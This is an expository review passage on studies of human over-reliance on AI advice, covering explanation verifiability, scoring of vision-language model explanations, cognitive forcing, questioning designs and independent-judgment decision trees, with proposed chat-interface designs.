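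Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people check an AI's answer when the benefit of checking outweighs the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the true exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are laborious to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it in any size of maze, presumably because they took so much effort to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

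In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown three wrong answers. More importantly, every wrong route in these studies crossed a wall, so every mistake was visible, whereas the explanation for a wrong photograph label can contain no visible mistake.

Checking a classifier's labels becomes less worthwhile as the classifier gets more accurate. Suppose it mislabels 16 photographs in 100 and a check catches half of its mistakes. A user who checks every label catches eight mistakes, or one for every 12 or 13 checks. If the classifier mislabels only two photographs in 100, she catches one mistake in 100 checks. Accepting labels unchecked may then be sensible, unless a mistake would have serious consequences. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person had good reason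 to expect the AI to do better, not by whether a particular answer turned out to be right.

Now suppose that a classifier labels a Burmese cat "Siamese". The two accounts make different predictions for a heatmap, a sentence and a chat:

- **Heatmap:** A bright patch on the sofa is a quick warning, but the label could still be right and the user must identify the cat herself. A patch on the cat's face tells her little, because both breeds have faces.
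- **Sentence:** "Dark ears and blue eyes" would expose the mistake, because the cat's eyes are yellow. "Dark ears and a short coat" could be true of either breed, so the mistake would survive the check.
- **Chat:** She can ask how to tell the breeds apart, learn that eye colour differs, and look at the eyes. This gives her the background knowledge that verification requires. But she has to think of the question and read the answer, and the photograph can't tell her whether the chatbot is right about the breeds.

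A heatmap takes the least effort to check but provides the least evidence. A chat can support the best check, though it takes the most effort. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases.

They also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. The claim about blue eyes is useful even if the classifier really relied on the sofa, because the user can check the eyes. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to learn from many photographs when the classifier tends to fail.

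### Scoring an explanation before people rely on it

If checking is too costly for the user, another model can do some of it. *Believing without Seeing* introduces two scores for the explanations that vision-language models give, both from 0 to 1:

- Visual fidelity = claims about the image that a verifier confirms ÷ all claims about the image that it checks
- Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies the model's answer) ÷ sum of P(explanation implies each possible answer)

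To calculate visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a clock, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The score measures the explanation's agreement with the image, although the word "fidelity" could suggest faithfulness to the model's computation. To calculate contrastiveness, the procedure hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, and a separate model estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each answer.

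In one example, a model was asked whether a photograph showed morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It answered "noon", though the right answer was "afternoon", and cited a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. The verifier confirmed half of these claims, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, while "dawn" added almost nothing. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. The explanation did not give the time on the clock, which would have separated noon from afternoon. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning against relying on the answer.

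The researchers tested whether such scores help people who cannot see the image, as when a blind person uses an app to describe a photograph. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each version of the test had 30 participants, who each judged ten answers. The table gives results for questions about everyday photographs. Accuracy excludes cases where participants said they were unsure.

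| | Explanation only | With a random score | With the two scores multiplied | With visual fidelity as a number | With visual fidelity in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% | 62.9% | 68.6% |
| Wrong answers believed | 60.7% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 58.7% | 45.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 14.0% | 18.0% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 11.3% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered false belief by 15.4 points. However, a random score lowered false belief by 10 points, so much of the combined score's effect on false belief may reflect general wariness. People shown the combined score also rejected fewer right answers, while those shown the random score rejected more. This is better evidence that the combined score helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

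Visual fidelity worked better when participants read which claims the verifier had confirmed and which it had not than when they saw a number. For contrastiveness, accuracy was higher with the number (64.1%) than with a list of the other answers that the explanation might support (61.3%).

Most of the extra work falls on the system, which has to run several models for each explanation. Scoring several thousand explanations cost the researchers about $120, so each one was cheap. They did not measure whether the scores slowed people down, because a timer controlled how soon participants could answer.

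The participants never saw the images they were asked about and had no conversation. People who can see a photograph may gain less, since they can check the explanation against it themselves. The explanations also came from LLaVA-1.5, an old model. On the same kind of question, the average gap in visual fidelity between right and wrong answers was 0.18 for LLaVA-1.5 but about 0.08 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. Newer models seem to describe images well even when they answer wrongly. The gap in contrastiveness did not shrink, so contrastiveness may be more useful than visual fidelity with current models.

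### Making people think before they accept

Even an easy check doesn't help if people don't do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", or interrupting people's quick judgments so that they think harder. They analysed data from 199 people who were shown photographs of meals and asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of flavour and carbohydrates. In a quarter of the photographs, it missed the most important ingredient.

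Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
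| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance substantially, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who got the explanation immediately were right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for those in the forcing designs. Some of the extra caution seems to have led people to reject good advice. On the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

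Participants could find the mistakes without much difficulty by comparing the AI's list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the bread was missing. Few did, and the cost-benefit account may explain why. Only the top performer in each batch of participants earned a bonus, so most people had little to gain from checking.

Besides the wait, forcing made the system seem more complex. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but average trust and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower with forcing. The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational, in that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. There was also some sign that forcing favours people who enjoy mental effort. Only they improved significantly on the complete task when the AI was wrong, though both they and others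 got better at finding the right ingredient.

This experiment used images but no dialogue. In the loan experiment, everyone also answered first, but people who then used a chat still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first may make people think, but it doesn't prevent what they read afterwards from misleading them.

### Asking instead of telling

A question can make people look for evidence without giving them a conclusion to accept. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. The AI explained to some participants what was wrong with a statement, and gave others the same kind of information as a question. Participants who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got explanations or no help.

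However, the AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether questions help people resist wrong advice. It used written statements rather than images or open conversation. A question can also steer people. For example, "Do you see the dark ears?" draws attention to a feature that fits "Siamese" and away from the yellow eyes, which do not fit.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI to help people evaluate claims. Socratic questioning, which leads people through an issue by asking questions, took participants 18.3 seconds longer than a plain answer (p < 0.001). Participants especially disliked the styles that asked questions. When asked which styles had made them reflect most, they often named Socratic questioning, but they often named the plain answer too.

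### Keeping the two judgments apart

All of these remedies try to make people better at handling advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving no advice at all. In its "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

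If people and the AI make mistakes independently, and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is:

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

Here *h* is each person's accuracy and *m* is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With *h* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.8, the tree would be right 82.6% of the time. In practice, some cases are hard for everyone, so mistakes often coincide and the formula tends to be too optimistic.

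Berger and colleagues tested the tree in a simulation, not with real teams. They used over 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments and paired people's unaided answers with the AI's. Across ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice.

Two of the datasets concerned skin cancer. In the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, the tree beat advice by 3.3 points (95% interval: 1.0 to 5.7) and beat advice with explanations by about 3. In a smaller dataset, with 20 dermatologists and 24 images, the tree beat advice by 4.7 points, but the interval included zero (−3.3 to 12.1). The tree also detected a larger share of the cancers in both datasets.

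The tree requires more human labour. Dermatologists and the AI disagreed on about a third of the images, so the tree needed 1.33 people per case in one dataset and 1.35 in the other. Some of its advantage may come from the extra person, since the people who received advice had no colleague to consult. The simulation can't show whether dermatologists would like working this way.

The tree also doesn't reject more of the AI's mistakes. When advised people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its right answers 34% of the time and kept their own right answers 80% of the time. Tie-breakers, who had only their own judgment, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

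In the earlier worked example, both the person and the AI were right on 45 images, only the AI on 25 and only the person on 15. At these rates, the person would get 65.5 images right with advice (45 + 8.5 + 12) and 69.8 with the tree (45 + 17.8 + 7). With the tree, the person gains about nine right answers by under-relying less on the AI but loses five by accepting more of its mistakes.

People in these datasets were mostly too reluctant to follow advice, but those who discussed loans with GPT-4 followed it too readily and rejected far fewer of the AI's mistakes than the tie-breakers did. An independent second person might therefore reduce over-reliance where a chatbot has increased it, but this is only a guess because the tasks are so different. The second person also has to be competent. On fake hotel reviews, which people judged barely better than chance, the tree did worse than some kinds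 of explained advice.

### Building the remedies into a chat

None of these experiments tested its remedy in a conversation about an image, so the designs that follow are inferences.

A chatbot could adapt cognitive forcing by asking for the user's own label before revealing the classifier's. If the labels differ, it could ask about a feature that distinguishes them, such as "What colour are the cat's eyes?" The user would answer from the photograph before reading any argument. A single question takes less time than a Socratic exchange, and basing it on both labels should make it less likely to steer the user towards the classifier's. Unlike the evaluative chat that failed to help with loans, this chatbot would hide the prediction until the user had looked at the evidence.

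Before the chatbot sends an explanation, a verifier could check each claim against the image. The chatbot could then tell the user, "I could not confirm that the eyes are blue", and mark the eyes on the photograph. Adding a heatmap to text similarly helped doctors find what to check. The verifier should preferably be a different model from the chatbot, because a model that has mistaken yellow eyes for blue may well confirm its own mistake.

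Describing the alternatives did not help people, so contrastiveness might work better as an internal check on explanations. If a draft explanation supports "Burmese" almost as strongly as "Siamese", the system could look for a feature that better distinguishes the two, or report that it has none. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built gives a similar warning when an explanation can't answer the user's question, but they did not test it with wrong advice.

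Independent judgment is the hardest remedy to combine with a chat, because users no longer judge independently once they have discussed the classifier's answer. The system would have to record the user's label first, then send any case where the user and classifier disagree to a colleague who has seen neither the classifier's label nor the conversation. The chat could come afterwards, to help both people learn from the case. Berger and colleagues used datasets with only two possible answers. A classifier with many categories would also need a rule for cases where all three labels differ.

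Following all these steps for every photograph would be slow, and a busy radiologist would probably stop using the system. Using them only when the user and the classifier disagree would save time but miss cases where both make the same mistake. A low visual fidelity or contrastiveness score could prompt a second look at some of those cases.
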